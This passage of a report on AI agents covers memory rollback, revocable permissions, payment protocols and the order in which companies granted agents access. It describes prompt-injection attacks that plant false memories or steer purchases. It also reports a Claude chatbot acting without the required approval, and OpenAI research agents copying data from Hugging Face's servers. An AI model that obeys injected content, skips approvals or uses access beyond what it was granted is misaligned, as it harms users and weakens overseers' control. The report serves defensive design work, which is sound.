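Once the company discovers the false rule about receipts, it has to correct the memory and deal with everything the assistant did because of that rule. Researchers have paid much less attention to these tasks than to helping agents remember. A June 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues classified 435 works, of which 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 200 with writing it, and only 66 with forgetting it. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

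The survey isn't a complete count of the field, and deciding which topics a paper covers takes judgement. But most of the search rounds targeted work on rollback, deletion and permissions, which should, if anything, have made such work look more common than it is.

The 27 works include three different kinds of rollback:

- Internal-state rollback restores what the agent has stored, for example by removing the false rule about receipts.
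- Workflow rollback deals with a task that the agent has partly finished, for example by withdrawing an expense claim it has begun to file.
- External-effect rollback tries to undo something that has already happened outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

Only the first of these involves memory alone, while the other two raise all the difficulties of restoration and compensation. Ding and colleagues think the total of 27 almost certainly overstates how many works can undo external effects.

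To find the affected actions, the company needs a record of which memories the assistant used for each one, and few systems keep such a record. Without it, the company may have to check every email the assistant has sent since March, even after learning that the rule was false.

Rollback can also cause new harm. Zheng and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, studied agents restored to an earlier point. The restored agent repeats its work but words its requests slightly differently, so an outside service may treat them as new. The assistant could pay for the same hotel twice, or use an approval it had already used up. To prevent this, the software has to record completed external actions and keep that record through the rollback.

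The survey also found little work on authority, its term for whatever permits a stored item to influence an action. Only 72 of the 435 works dealt with it. Suppose a manager approves one hotel above the nightly cap, and the assistant remembers that the manager accepts such hotels. The memory works like a standing permission, though nobody granted one. The survey cites research in which routine interactions gradually weakened an agent's habit of asking for confirmation. A company can limit this by keeping permissions in the harness, where somebody can revoke them, and never letting a memory replace an approval.

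### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to let the agent save less. Dash and colleagues recommend precise rules about what an agent may store, instead of vague ones such as "save important information". The office assistant could save travel preferences that employees state themselves, and nothing from websites or email. It would lose some useful facts, such as a hotel's check-in time, but could look them up again.

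A rule like this depends on knowing where the information came from. One approach is to label outside content as untrusted when the agent reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues combined such labels with an instruction not to form memories from labelled content, then let the attackers adapt to the defence. False preferences and beliefs got into memory at most 3% of the time on four of the six models, but 26% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 56% on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The labels work only if the model follows the instruction. A check in the software that writes the memory would be more reliable, provided the label is still attached at that point.

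Source labels are also useful after an attack. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from. If the company learns that a hotel's website was malicious, it can look up the sessions that visited it and review what they saved. But a false rule may lose its label when it is summarized. Labels can also conflict with privacy. A log that nobody can alter is good evidence of where a memory came from, but it may preserve information that a user wants erased.

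Expiry dates limit how long an overlooked memory can do harm. If the assistant deleted unconfirmed memories after 30 days, the false rule from March would be gone by May. But no single period suits every memory, since a seat preference may hold for years while a travel date is useless after the trip. Expiry also doesn't stop an attack that acts the next day. And if each use renews a memory, a false rule that the agent follows every week will never expire. Dash and colleagues describe a similar danger in agents that refine their own procedures, because each run that finishes without an error makes a malicious step look better tested.

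Separate stores limit how far a bad memory can spread. ChatGPT and Claude can both keep a project's memories separate, so a false rule planted during one client's project wouldn't affect another's. Anthropic's hosted agents can also use a shared read-only store alongside individual writable ones. The company could put its real expense rules in the read-only store, where a malicious website couldn't get the assistant to overwrite them. Separation helps less within a project, and false memories are most likely to resurface in tasks related to their subject, which will often be in the same project.

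Restoring an earlier copy is the simplest repair when the company knows roughly when the attack happened. Anthropic's hosted agents can return to an earlier version of their memory, and some ChatGPT plans keep a version history of saved memories. Restoring also discards good changes made since that version, so deleting the bad entries one by one may be better if the log identifies them all.

Restoring an old copy may also bring back information that somebody asked the company to delete, such as the knee injury. Anthropic lets developers remove content from the history as well as from the current version, which prevents this if they remember to do it. They also have to delete the conversation in which the assistant read the malicious page. Otherwise, a process that builds memories from past chats could find the false rule there and save it again.

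## Connected accounts and payment rights

The false rule about receipts could do harm in May only because the assistant could still send email. Much of an office assistant's work happens inside accounts such as a mailbox, and it will eventually need to make payments too. Other companies run the mail service, the bank and the card network, so how much the assistant's owner can take back depends partly on what those companies' systems allow.

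### Tokens and what they cover

When an employee connects a calendar through OAuth, the calendar service shows a list of permissions and, once the employee agrees, issues a token to the assistant's software. The token has a scope, which is the set of actions it allows, such as reading events but not creating them. It usually has an expiry date. The software sends the token with every request, and the service checks it before responding.

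Scopes are often broader than the task. An employee may want the assistant only to move meetings that clash with a trip to Lyon, but the closest scope on offer may cover every event in the calendar. Zhou and Zhang note that industry standards, including the Model Context Protocol's rules on authorisation, use coarse scopes, while several research systems tie a permission to a single operation. In one of these systems, SUDP, the user approves a standard description of the operation, and a separate program that holds the credential carries out only operations that match the description. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding agent-specific credentials to OAuth and translating permissions written in ordinary language into settings that people can audit.

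Even a narrow scope, such as read-only access to a mailbox, may let an agent get into its owner's other accounts, because many websites send password-reset links by email. Keeping the assistant out of the airline account achieves little if it can request a new password there and read the email that follows.

An agent can also pass its access on. Suppose the assistant asks a second agent to book trains, and that agent needs to see the traveller's calendar. If the assistant hands over its own token, the second agent gets the same access, and the calendar service can't tell the two apart. A safer design uses tokens that a holder can restrict but never widen, such as Macaroons. The assistant could turn its token for the whole calendar into one that only reads events and expires in an hour. The booking agent could restrict that token further before passing it to a third agent. The cryptography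 guarantees that no copy permits more than the original, but it can't guarantee that the restrictions suit the task, which in some systems are chosen by a language model.

### After the token is withdrawn

A token may keep working for a while after the company revokes it. If the calendar service looks up each token in its own records, the revocation takes effect at the next request. If the service checks only the token's signature and expiry date, the token works until it expires, so a short expiry limits the damage. Many services issue a short-lived token and a longer-lived one that the software uses to get new short-lived tokens. The company has to cancel the longer-lived token, or the assistant's software can keep renewing its access.

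If the system has recorded which tokens came from which, it can cut off agents further down the chain. MiniScope, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, cancels every session token that depends on an authorisation the user has withdrawn. Without such a record, the booking agent may keep a working token after the assistant has lost its own, and may carry on with a job the assistant has dropped.

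Permission for queued work needs to be checked again before the work is carried out. Suppose the assistant prepares an email on Friday to go out on Monday, and over the weekend the manager withdraws its permission to write to that client. If the message is waiting in the assistant's own software, the software can check the permission again before sending it. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording which version of a grant authorised each operation, so that on Monday the software can detect that Friday's version is no longer valid. If the assistant has already scheduled the message with the mail service, somebody has to cancel it there.

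Changes the assistant made to the account's settings also remain after it is disconnected. A rule that forwards incoming mail to an outside address keeps working because it runs inside the mail service and doesn't need the assistant's token. A folder the assistant shared with a stranger stays shared. Anyone who disconnects an assistant after an incident should check the account's forwarding rules, sharing settings and list of other connected apps.

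The service that runs the account can also end the access, even if the user wants to keep it. An airline might forbid software from operating its customers' accounts, to prevent fraud or to keep customers seeing its advertising. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to compare three ways of deciding who has the final say. If the platform decides, it can protect its systems, but users and agent developers invest less because the platform may shut them out later. If the user decides, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to other people. Zhang and Xu favour a third arrangement, in which a platform must admit agents that meet a verifiable standard and may refuse the rest. One requirement is that users can revoke the agent's access. Their simulations illustrate the argument with assumed values and don't estimate effects on any real platform.

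### What users can change

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals for letting individual users set an agent's permissions. Eight were peer-reviewed, 12 were preprints and one was an open-source system without a paper. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. Two of those six allow changes only between sessions, so a user can't restrict an agent in the middle of a long task. Two other systems adjust their rules based on what the user allows or denies, but users can't prevent or reverse the adjustment.

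Delegated tokens and queued work make it difficult to revoke permissions during a task, so a design should specify how revocation would work. Some researchers may instead have considered permission editing routine engineering for a finished product, and so left it out.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. These generally let users change permissions over time, but with serious gaps.

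Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, had no setting for withdrawing access to a folder. A new session started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and kept the permission when reopened. The only permanent remedies the researchers found were the operating system's own controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

The Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking under the "needs approval" setting. In one test it created an email draft, and the call's technical record showed that the software had marked approval as unnecessary. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. No setting made Claude ask every time, since the only other options were to always allow the action or to block it.

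ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and users couldn't approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, the researchers found no way to set permissions for the browser. ChatGPT used the browser to open Gmail, which would have required permission in chat mode. Codex had a clear switch for its automatic reviewer, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

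All five products are closed, so Michael and Roesner could observe only how they behaved, and the companies may have changed them since. The review also cites an earlier survey of 18 web agents, by Zhang and Wang, which also found missing or deceptive options for revoking access.

### Four ways to let an agent pay

A company that wants its assistant to book hotels can give it a capped card, a signed authorisation for a single purchase, a wallet with money in it, or the right to make bank transfers. The company can stop the assistant from starting new payments in all four cases, but what happens to a payment that has already started depends on which one it chose.

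| Method | Who can stop a payment | Until when | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card with a spending cap | The card issuer, by declining it; the seller, by cancelling it | The issuer until it approves the payment; the seller until it collects the money | Buyer, seller or issuer, depending on the network's rules and local law |
| Signed authorisation for one purchase | Whoever can revoke it; anyone who has to check it before paying | Until the seller uses it to take the payment | The same as for the card or account behind it |
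| Funded wallet | The company's own spending controls; the service that settles the payment | Until settlement, which can take about a second | Usually the buyer, unless the seller agrees to a refund |
| Bank transfer rights | The bank, or the company by cancelling a pending transfer | Until the bank sends the money | Usually the payer, unless the law or the bank's terms provide for reimbursement |

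A cap on a card limits the total loss, but the assistant can still waste the whole amount. With a cap of €500 a month, it could book five wrong rooms at €100 each. The company can freeze the card once it notices, but that won't cancel the bookings. The company would have to ask the hotels for refunds or dispute the charges through the card issuer, which may return the money at the hotel's expense.

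A dispute may be hard to win if the agent made the mistake. The hotel offered a room, received a valid payment and held the room, so the company can't easily argue that the hotel should bear the loss. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer among those who might be accountable for a wrong purchase. The protocol is meant to supply evidence, and the payment networks determine who is liable.

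An authorisation for one purchase is narrower than a capped card because it names the seller and the amount, so the assistant can't spend what is left on something else. It is also less convenient, since each purchase needs a new authorisation. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* describes an option in between, tokens from Visa and Mastercard that an agent can use with many sellers, within limits based on what the customer asked for.

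The assistant can't spend more from a funded wallet than the company has put in, but the money is much harder to get back. Bank transfers are also hard to recover, and they put more money at risk because they draw on the company's main account. An instant transfer can arrive within seconds, after which the payer's bank can only ask for the money back. For the office assistant, a card with a low cap or an authorisation for each booking would be far easier to justify than either a funded wallet or bank transfer rights.

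### AP2's signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for proving that a user has authorised an agent's purchase, in September 2025. The proof consists of mandates, digitally signed records that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) compares mandates to the signed, expiring tokens of OAuth, but notes that agents are meant to use mandates without a user in session.

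If the user is present, the process resembles ordinary online shopping. The agent fills a basket, the merchant signs it, and the user approves the exact purchase. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases in the user's absence. Suppose a traveller wants the assistant to book one hotel room in Lyon for under €180 a night as soon as one becomes available:

1. The traveller approves the conditions on a screen that must run ordinary code and not a language model, so that the assistant can't misrepresent them. This creates "open" mandates, which only this assistant's key can use.
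2. The assistant finds a room, and the hotel signs the details of the booking.
3. The assistant signs "closed" mandates for that exact booking. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the details the hotel signed, so the assistant can't reuse it for another room.
4. The company that holds the traveller's card details checks the payment mandates against the traveller's conditions and issues a payment token.
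5. The hotel checks the checkout mandates and takes the payment. The assistant receives signed receipts for the booking and the payment.

Either the hotel or the company that holds the card details can interrupt this process and ask the traveller to approve the final purchase in person. As another safeguard, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. A sample mandate in the documentation, for a pair of trainers, lasts one hour.

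The signatures show what the traveller and the assistant approved, but not whether the assistant chose well. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Mandate* that an attacker doesn't need to forge a mandate if they can influence what the agent reads before it signs. A malicious listing could lead the assistant to choose the attacker's hotel at €179 a night, and every later check would succeed. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2, rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed, so their results show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they happen.

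### Stripe's tokens and x402's wallets

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have a different scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which works with merchants' existing payment systems. The merchant keeps the official record of the basket, and the agent sends a token instead of the buyer's card number.

According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the token is valid for one seller, up to a maximum amount, until an expiry time. The agent sets the maximum to match the total price. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* allows $10, lasts 24 hours, and has a field for how much the seller has already collected. The agent's side can revoke the token at any time, and the seller can't start a payment with it after that. Revoking the token doesn't reverse a payment the seller has already taken, so the buyer would need a refund. Stripe notifies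 both sides when a seller uses a token or when it stops being valid, so the company can tell whether it revoked the token in time.

The third scheme, x402, is designed for software that buys things such as data or computing from other software. It is named after 402, the web's status code for "payment required". When an agent requests something that costs money, the server replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the server delivers after verifying the payment. The signature covers the amount, recipient, network and expiry, so nobody can change them afterwards.

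According to Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company where x402 began, the buyer needs a wallet holding USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The two standard kinds of payment can't be reversed once they settle, and there are no chargebacks. A refund is a new transfer that the seller chooses to make. Coinbase acknowledges that this protects sellers and leaves buyers responsible for choosing whom to pay. Its software lets buyers cap each payment and the total over a period, and restrict payments to approved recipients, but only in the TypeScript version, not the Python one. Its directory of sellers lists any service that has received a payment through its system, and Coinbase doesn't promise that the service works.

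Sellers can lose money through x402 too. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined its rules for Cardano, a blockchain on which a recent payment can still be rolled back. The rules recommend that the seller wait for confirmation but don't require it. A seller could therefore deliver before confirmation, lose the payment in a rollback and have no way to recover what it delivered.

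Jiang and colleagues found this with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. Their 86 cases covered AP2, ACP, x402 and a fourth protocol, MPP. Of these cases, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 were new inconsistencies. They confirmed ten representative findings with working attacks, code or data formats, or executable traces. The others are gaps in the models, which a careful implementation might already close. Many of the problems arise when each step is valid on its own but the combined result isn't what the user authorised, for instance because of a retry or a second session.

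### One ticket, two agents

Zhou and Zhang give a simple example in which a manager authorises an assistant to buy one conference ticket. Tickets are scarce, so the assistant asks two purchasing agents to try different sellers and gives each permission to buy one. Both succeed, and the company now has two tickets. Neither agent exceeded its limit, and checking either agent's token would have revealed nothing wrong.

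The solution is to keep one shared record of how many tickets the task still allows. Before buying, each agent has to reserve a ticket in that record:

| Event | Tickets still available to reserve |
|---|---|
| The manager authorises one ticket | 1 |
| A asks to reserve it, and the software agrees | 0 |
| B asks to reserve it, and the software refuses | 0 |
| A's purchase succeeds, and the software marks the ticket as bought | 0 |

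The software has to check the number and reduce it in one indivisible step. Otherwise A and B could both read "1" before either had changed it to "0", and both would go ahead. If A's purchase definitely fails, the software releases the reservation and B can try.

Suppose that A places its order and the connection times out. The seller may have received the order, so if A tries again, it may buy a second ticket. The reservation doesn't prevent this, because A already holds it. A needs to send the same purchase identifier with every attempt, so that a seller that supports duplicate detection can recognise the second request and avoid selling another ticket. The identifier wouldn't have stopped B, because B's order would have had a different one, so the company needs both the reservation and the identifier.

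The identifier doesn't help if A tries another website after the timeout, because that site has no record of the first order. The software should therefore keep the reservation and block all agents from buying elsewhere until the seller confirms what happened to that order, even if the manager cancels the task. Tickets may sell out before the seller replies.

Payment schemes provide parts of this solution. Coinbase's spending controls reserve the money before a payment goes out and keep the reservation if the outcome is unclear. Sending the same signed payment twice is safe, but creating a new payment while the first is pending can charge the buyer twice. An extension to x402 adds a fixed identifier for each request, but developers have to turn it on.

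AP2 prohibits an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a receipt showing that a merchant or payment company rejected the previous one. An agent that follows this rule won't buy twice after a timeout. But AP2 also treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so relying on the agent alone to obey would be unwise. Aviv and colleagues therefore say that the parties who check mandates must reject reused ones and enforce any cumulative limits. For a budget or a recurring purchase, this means someone has to track every earlier use.

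The case of A and B falls largely outside AP2, because version 0.2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. Stripe's tokens alone wouldn't solve it either. If the assistant gave each agent a $300 token for a different seller, each token would enforce only its own maximum, so the agents could spend $600 between them. The company would have to keep the shared record in its own software and issue a token only after a successful reservation.

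### ChatGPT agent's record with money

Before these schemes existed, the main protection was that the model asked the user first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reports that the company trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase, sending an email or taking another action with outside effects. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and 91% of all relevant actions. OpenAI considered the 91% figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test.

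OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse some financial tasks altogether, including transfers between accounts. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, a lower rate than two versions of its predecessor, Operator, which refused 92% and 98%.

The two results are compatible because one test measured whether the agent asked before completing a transaction, and the other measured whether it declined a task it should never have started. In the 11% of cases where it didn't refuse, it might still have asked the user before moving any money. Asking would help if the user had made the request carelessly, but not if they were determined to make the transfer. Anthropic's later study of coding agents also showed that users don't always read confirmation requests carefully.

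Since then, developers have begun to replace confirmation of each purchase with limits that users approve in advance. AP2's rules for absent users work this way, and so do the spending limits in the agreement between Visa and OpenAI. OpenAI's newer agents, dots, are always on, so a user may not be there to confirm a purchase. The change also moves part of the enforcement from the model to the payment system, because a card issuer can decline a payment above the limit even if the model submits it without checking with the user.

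That protection covers only payments made with the restricted credential. If the assistant can also sign in to the company's bank through a browser, it can attempt a transfer there, and the cap on its card won't apply. The company would then depend, as ChatGPT agent's users did in 2025, on the bank's checks and on the model refusing the transfer.

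## The order developers have followed

On 23 March 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services, such as Expedia and Instacart, all at the same time, though at first only for people from a waiting list. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company began testing memory in February 2024 and started selling products inside the chat window in September 2025. By December 2026, subscribers paying $20 a month could have a dot with its own computer, a memory and access to their accounts.

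### Dates at three companies

The table gives the month in which each company first announced a kind of access for any group of users, however small.

| Access | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | March 2023, waiting list | March 2025, paying US users | March 2023, with the launch of its chatbot, Bard |
| Code execution | March 2023, waiting list | October 2024, preview | June 2023 |
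| Memory | February 2024, small test group | August 2025, search over past chats | November 2024, paying users |
| Connected accounts | May 2024, files the user picks; May 2025, searches by ChatGPT | April 2025, Gmail and Google Calendar | September 2023, Gmail, Docs and Drive |
| Computer control | January 2025, limited preview | October 2024, beta for developers | December 2024, selected testers |
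| Purchases | January 2025, on shops' websites; September 2025, in the chat | August 2025, on shops' websites, for 1,000 testers | November 2025, in Google Search |

The three companies added these kinds of access in quite different orders. Google connected its chatbot to people's mailboxes more than a year before giving it a memory, while OpenAI added memory first. Anthropic let Claude operate a computer five months before Claude's own app could search the web. The companies faced much the same dangers, so if the danger of each kind of access had determined the order, their orders should have been more alike.

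Some of the differences have simple explanations. Google already ran the mailboxes that Bard connected to, so it didn't need anyone else's agreement. Anthropic's early computer control was for developers, who had to supply the computer and could choose an isolated one. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) credits Anthropic with pioneering this kind of access but adds that it is still not a mainstream part of how most people work on a computer.

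All three companies added purchasing late. The delay may reflect concern about risk, but purchasing also requires agreements with shops and payment companies, or an agent good enough to get through a checkout page.

### Read-only browsing and offline code

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes how the company limited the first access it gave ChatGPT. The browser could only send requests that retrieve pages, so ChatGPT could read a shop's website but couldn't submit an order form. OpenAI wrote that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. The code sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI accepted that this made the sandbox less useful, but called the restriction "the right initial tradeoff".

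Plugins, the connections to outside services, went further because they could act in another company's systems when the user explicitly asked. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions or misuse the information they received. OpenAI cited these findings as one reason for starting with a small group.

ChatGPT could therefore take some actions in other companies' systems in its first month with tools. Since then, OpenAI has mostly been deciding how much of each kind of access to allow, and to whom. A list of launch dates doesn't show this, because "browsing" meant reading pages in 2023 but by 2026 included filling in a passport renewal form.

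OpenAI could start with browsing partly because Microsoft had already done much of the work of ranking reliable sources and filtering out problematic content. ChatGPT's browser found pages through Microsoft's Bing search service, and OpenAI said it inherited this work.

The plugins were the riskiest of the three and the least popular. In June 2023, Willison noted a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the plugins did not yet have product-market fit, meaning not enough people wanted them. Willison used browsing and code execution every day but had found no outside plugin worth keeping.

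### Operator's tasks, sorted by reversibility

Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, could click and type on websites in its own browser. To decide what it should be allowed to do, OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could cause and how easily they could be reversed, according to the *Operator System Card* (2025).

OpenAI's Operator could buy shoes, but it had to ask the user before completing the purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transactions and share trading. On email and similar sites, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, a safeguard OpenAI calls watch mode.

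OpenAI had tested the model without these safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Eight were reversible within minutes. The other five were at least partly irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong food order and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date.

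The reminder shows why OpenAI needed to consider severity as well as reversibility, because the date is easy to correct but the user may already have missed a dose. OpenAI estimates that asking for confirmation reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a larger test of 607 tasks, the finished model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

OpenAI first gave Operator to a limited group so that it could monitor real use closely before a broader release. It had asked outside testers to avoid causing real harm, so they sometimes built fake websites and mailboxes to attack. OpenAI admitted that their findings might not capture the worst cases.

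OpenAI's published reasons for this launch come closer to a principle about what an agent can undo than its reasons for any other launch. But OpenAI used them to set limits within one kind of access, and did not claim that they explained why computer control came after memory.

### ChatGPT agent's launch limits

In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with deep research, its tool for writing reports from many online sources, to create ChatGPT agent. The agent had a browser, a terminal for running commands, and access to connected accounts such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) acknowledges that the extra tools and larger audience raised the overall risk.

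The agent did better than Operator on some tests of resisting prompt injection and worse on others. In its visual browser, it ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time, against 89% for the newer of two Operator models. But when an attack tried to make it fetch private data and send it out, it resisted only 67% of the time, against 75%. OpenAI points out that these tests covered the model without the filters, monitors and confirmations around it.

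OpenAI compensated by restricting what the agent could combine:

| Limit in July 2025 | Reason OpenAI gave | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | An injection could try to extract what ChatGPT remembered | No announced date for a change; dots have had memory since their launch in 2026 |
| Terminal could only download images, certain datasets and related information | Prompt injection | No announced change |
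| User had to supervise the browser on sensitive sites | Prompt injection and mistakes | Still in the help page after the product closed; its successor lets users step away |
| Connected accounts were for reading, and the user had to sign in through the browser before the agent could act | None specific to this limit | ChatGPT had gained the ability to make changes in several connected apps by March 2026 |

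OpenAI wrote that it might revisit each of the first three limits, but it didn't record publicly when or why it did. The product's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025), have only two entries. One covers the agent's launch, and the other, from three weeks later, covers its extension to business and university customers.

Outside descriptions of ChatGPT Agent disagree about whether it has memory. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, a profile hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says the agent can access past chats and stored memories. It also says OpenAI disabled memory at launch, and gives no date for a change. Adversa AI's *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks*, an undated rating by a security company, counts the lack of memory between sessions in the agent's favor. One of these may be out of date, or the index may be describing ChatGPT in general.

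An agent without memory can't save a false rule from a website and act on it two months later. If OpenAI turned memory on without announcing it, a company that used such a rating to decide what to connect could have gone on relying on a protection that no longer existed.

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still describes the supervision requirement, but now opens by saying that the agent is no longer available and sends users to ChatGPT Work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Work could operate some websites where the user had signed in, and that users could "hand off a task and step away". Work asks for confirmation before consequential actions, such as completing a payment. The announcement doesn't mention any site where the user has to stay and watch.

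In the thirteen months between the two policies, the models improved, and OpenAI may well have found that confirmation and monitoring were enough. It had said at the agent's launch that it would keep adjusting how much oversight it required from users. But it replaced the product instead of announcing that it was ending a safeguard, so it never had to explain why supervision was no longer necessary.

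The easing of the restriction on connected accounts has the clearest dates. In March 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT make changes in connected Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox accounts. In April, ChatGPT became able to send email from a shared Outlook mailbox, and in June, users who had connected Gmail or Outlook could send a draft without leaving the chat. In the release notes, OpenAI presents these as new features and does not discuss its earlier caution.

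### ChatGPT Work and dots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which includes Codex, on 9 July 2026 for long tasks involving many files and apps. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026) reports that people had begun using Codex for much more than programming, so OpenAI was partly following what its customers already did.

For business and university customers on the web and mobile, Work was off by default during a two-week preview. After that, it turned on automatically unless an administrator had opted out. An employer that made no decision would have had Work off in July and on in August.

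Access widened over the next two months. On 13 August, OpenAI added Computer History, an optional record of what a user does in selected apps and websites. On 25 August, Work gained access to signed-in websites. A session can stay signed in for later tasks, which turns access for one job into standing access, though users can delete the browsing data. The same day, OpenAI let paying users set tasks to start automatically when a new email or Slack message arrives.

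That last change let people other than the user set the agent to work. An office assistant set up this way would start reading a stranger's email as soon as it arrived, with nobody present to notice a suspicious instruction in it. Actions that need approval still wait for the user, so the protection depends on which actions need approval.

OpenAI also reduced how often ChatGPT asks for permission. In June 2026, it let users choose whether ChatGPT asks every time it uses an app, before any change, or only before important changes. In September, OpenAI stopped requiring separate permission each time ChatGPT used newly connected health records, unless the user had chosen stricter settings. ChatGPT still has to ask before a sensitive action, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data.

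Dots followed on 29 September. The first users were adults on OpenAI's more expensive Pro and Business Premium plans, though Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Large organisations at first got dots as a beta that was off by default. A month later, some US users could text their dots, and the dots could text them first.

A dot has all three things that ChatGPT agent had in 2025, and the memory that OpenAI had withheld from it. OpenAI had treated that combination as too exposed to prompt injections, but 14 months later it offered the combination in an agent that keeps working between conversations. A user can still define what the dot may do on its own.

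On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the $20 plan in supported regions and to Pro users in Europe. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies OpenAI's entries, reports that eligible US users can also use a new ChatGPT Wallet.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in the middle of this expansion. OpenAI's research agents finished copying data from the company's servers four days after Work launched. In late August, Work gained access to signed-in websites while OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold because of the incident. The two decisions are consistent, since the research agents had been running without the normal product safeguards. But the incident seems to have changed OpenAI's research environment much more than the order in which it released features.

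Forlini reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, by an unspecified time to add safeguards after the break-in, then released it first to a limited set of business customers. OpenAI also told Forlini that the limited release would give it time to add computing capacity, because Astra is a very large model. A limited first release can therefore be both a safety measure and a way to ration computing capacity, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted here.

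### OpenClaw and access all at once

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, has no such sequence. It runs on a computer the user chooses, which may be the one that holds their files and passwords. The user can connect it to a messaging account, a browser, the command line and memory stored in ordinary files on the first day. They don't have to join a waiting list or wait while subscribers to a more expensive plan get access first.

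OpenClaw users can read the code, inspect the memory files and decide which account to add next, so they have more control than OpenAI's customers. A careful user could follow a stricter order than any company has, for example by running OpenClaw for a month on a spare computer without connecting any accounts.

Because users run their own copies of OpenClaw, nobody can withdraw its access centrally. OpenAI can quickly switch off a feature for everyone. OpenClaw's developers can publish a safer version, but they can't make people install it, and they don't hold the credentials that users have given their copies. If a flaw appears, each user has to find out about it and revoke the access themselves.

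Having all the access at once doesn't make every part of an agent weak. OpenClaw resisted the memory attacks by Dash and colleagues much better than Hermes did. But OpenClaw's users still have to notice combinations of access that a company might have prevented. OpenAI prevented one in 2025 by withholding memory from an agent that read untrusted websites.

### Withdrawals and resistance

OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's browsing on 3 July 2023, less than two months after offering it to all Plus subscribers. The feature sometimes gave users the full text of a web page when they asked for it, which OpenAI described as displaying content "in ways we don't want". Those pages would include articles that publishers charge for.

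Browsing returned for paying users on 27 September, 86 days after OpenAI withdrew it. In its notice, OpenAI mentioned direct links to sources but didn't explain what it had fixed. The trouble had come from what the browser could read. The original safety precautions had focused on ChatGPT submitting forms and making other transactions, so a read-only browser had looked like the safe choice. The problem didn't stop OpenAI from granting more access. Three days after withdrawing browsing, it began giving code execution to all Plus subscribers.

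Microsoft met much stronger resistance to Recall, which it announced in May 2024. Recall would save an image of a Windows user's screen every few seconds so the user could search for anything they had seen. It raised the same question as persistent memory, even though it was not an agent, because it would keep a detailed record that most people had never asked for.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, showed that other programs on the computer could read the stored text. The UK's data protection regulator also made enquiries. On 7 June, Microsoft announced that Recall would be off by default and would require users to prove their identity before searching. Six days later, just before the planned release, it postponed Recall. Testers received it in November 2024 and the public in April 2025, about ten months late.

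The objections led Microsoft to change the release date, encrypt the feature's storage and make the feature opt-in. Critics could influence the design because Microsoft had described the feature, and some of them had examined it, before it reached ordinary customers. ChatGPT's users had no such chance to object when supervision on sensitive sites disappeared along with the product that required it.

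OpenAI's Computer History, released two years after the dispute over Recall, avoids several of the same complaints. It is off by default, records events instead of screenshots, leaves out private browsing, and lets users delete individual items. OpenAI doesn't mention Recall, so we can only guess whether it influenced the design. OpenAI released Computer History in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK a week after the initial release.

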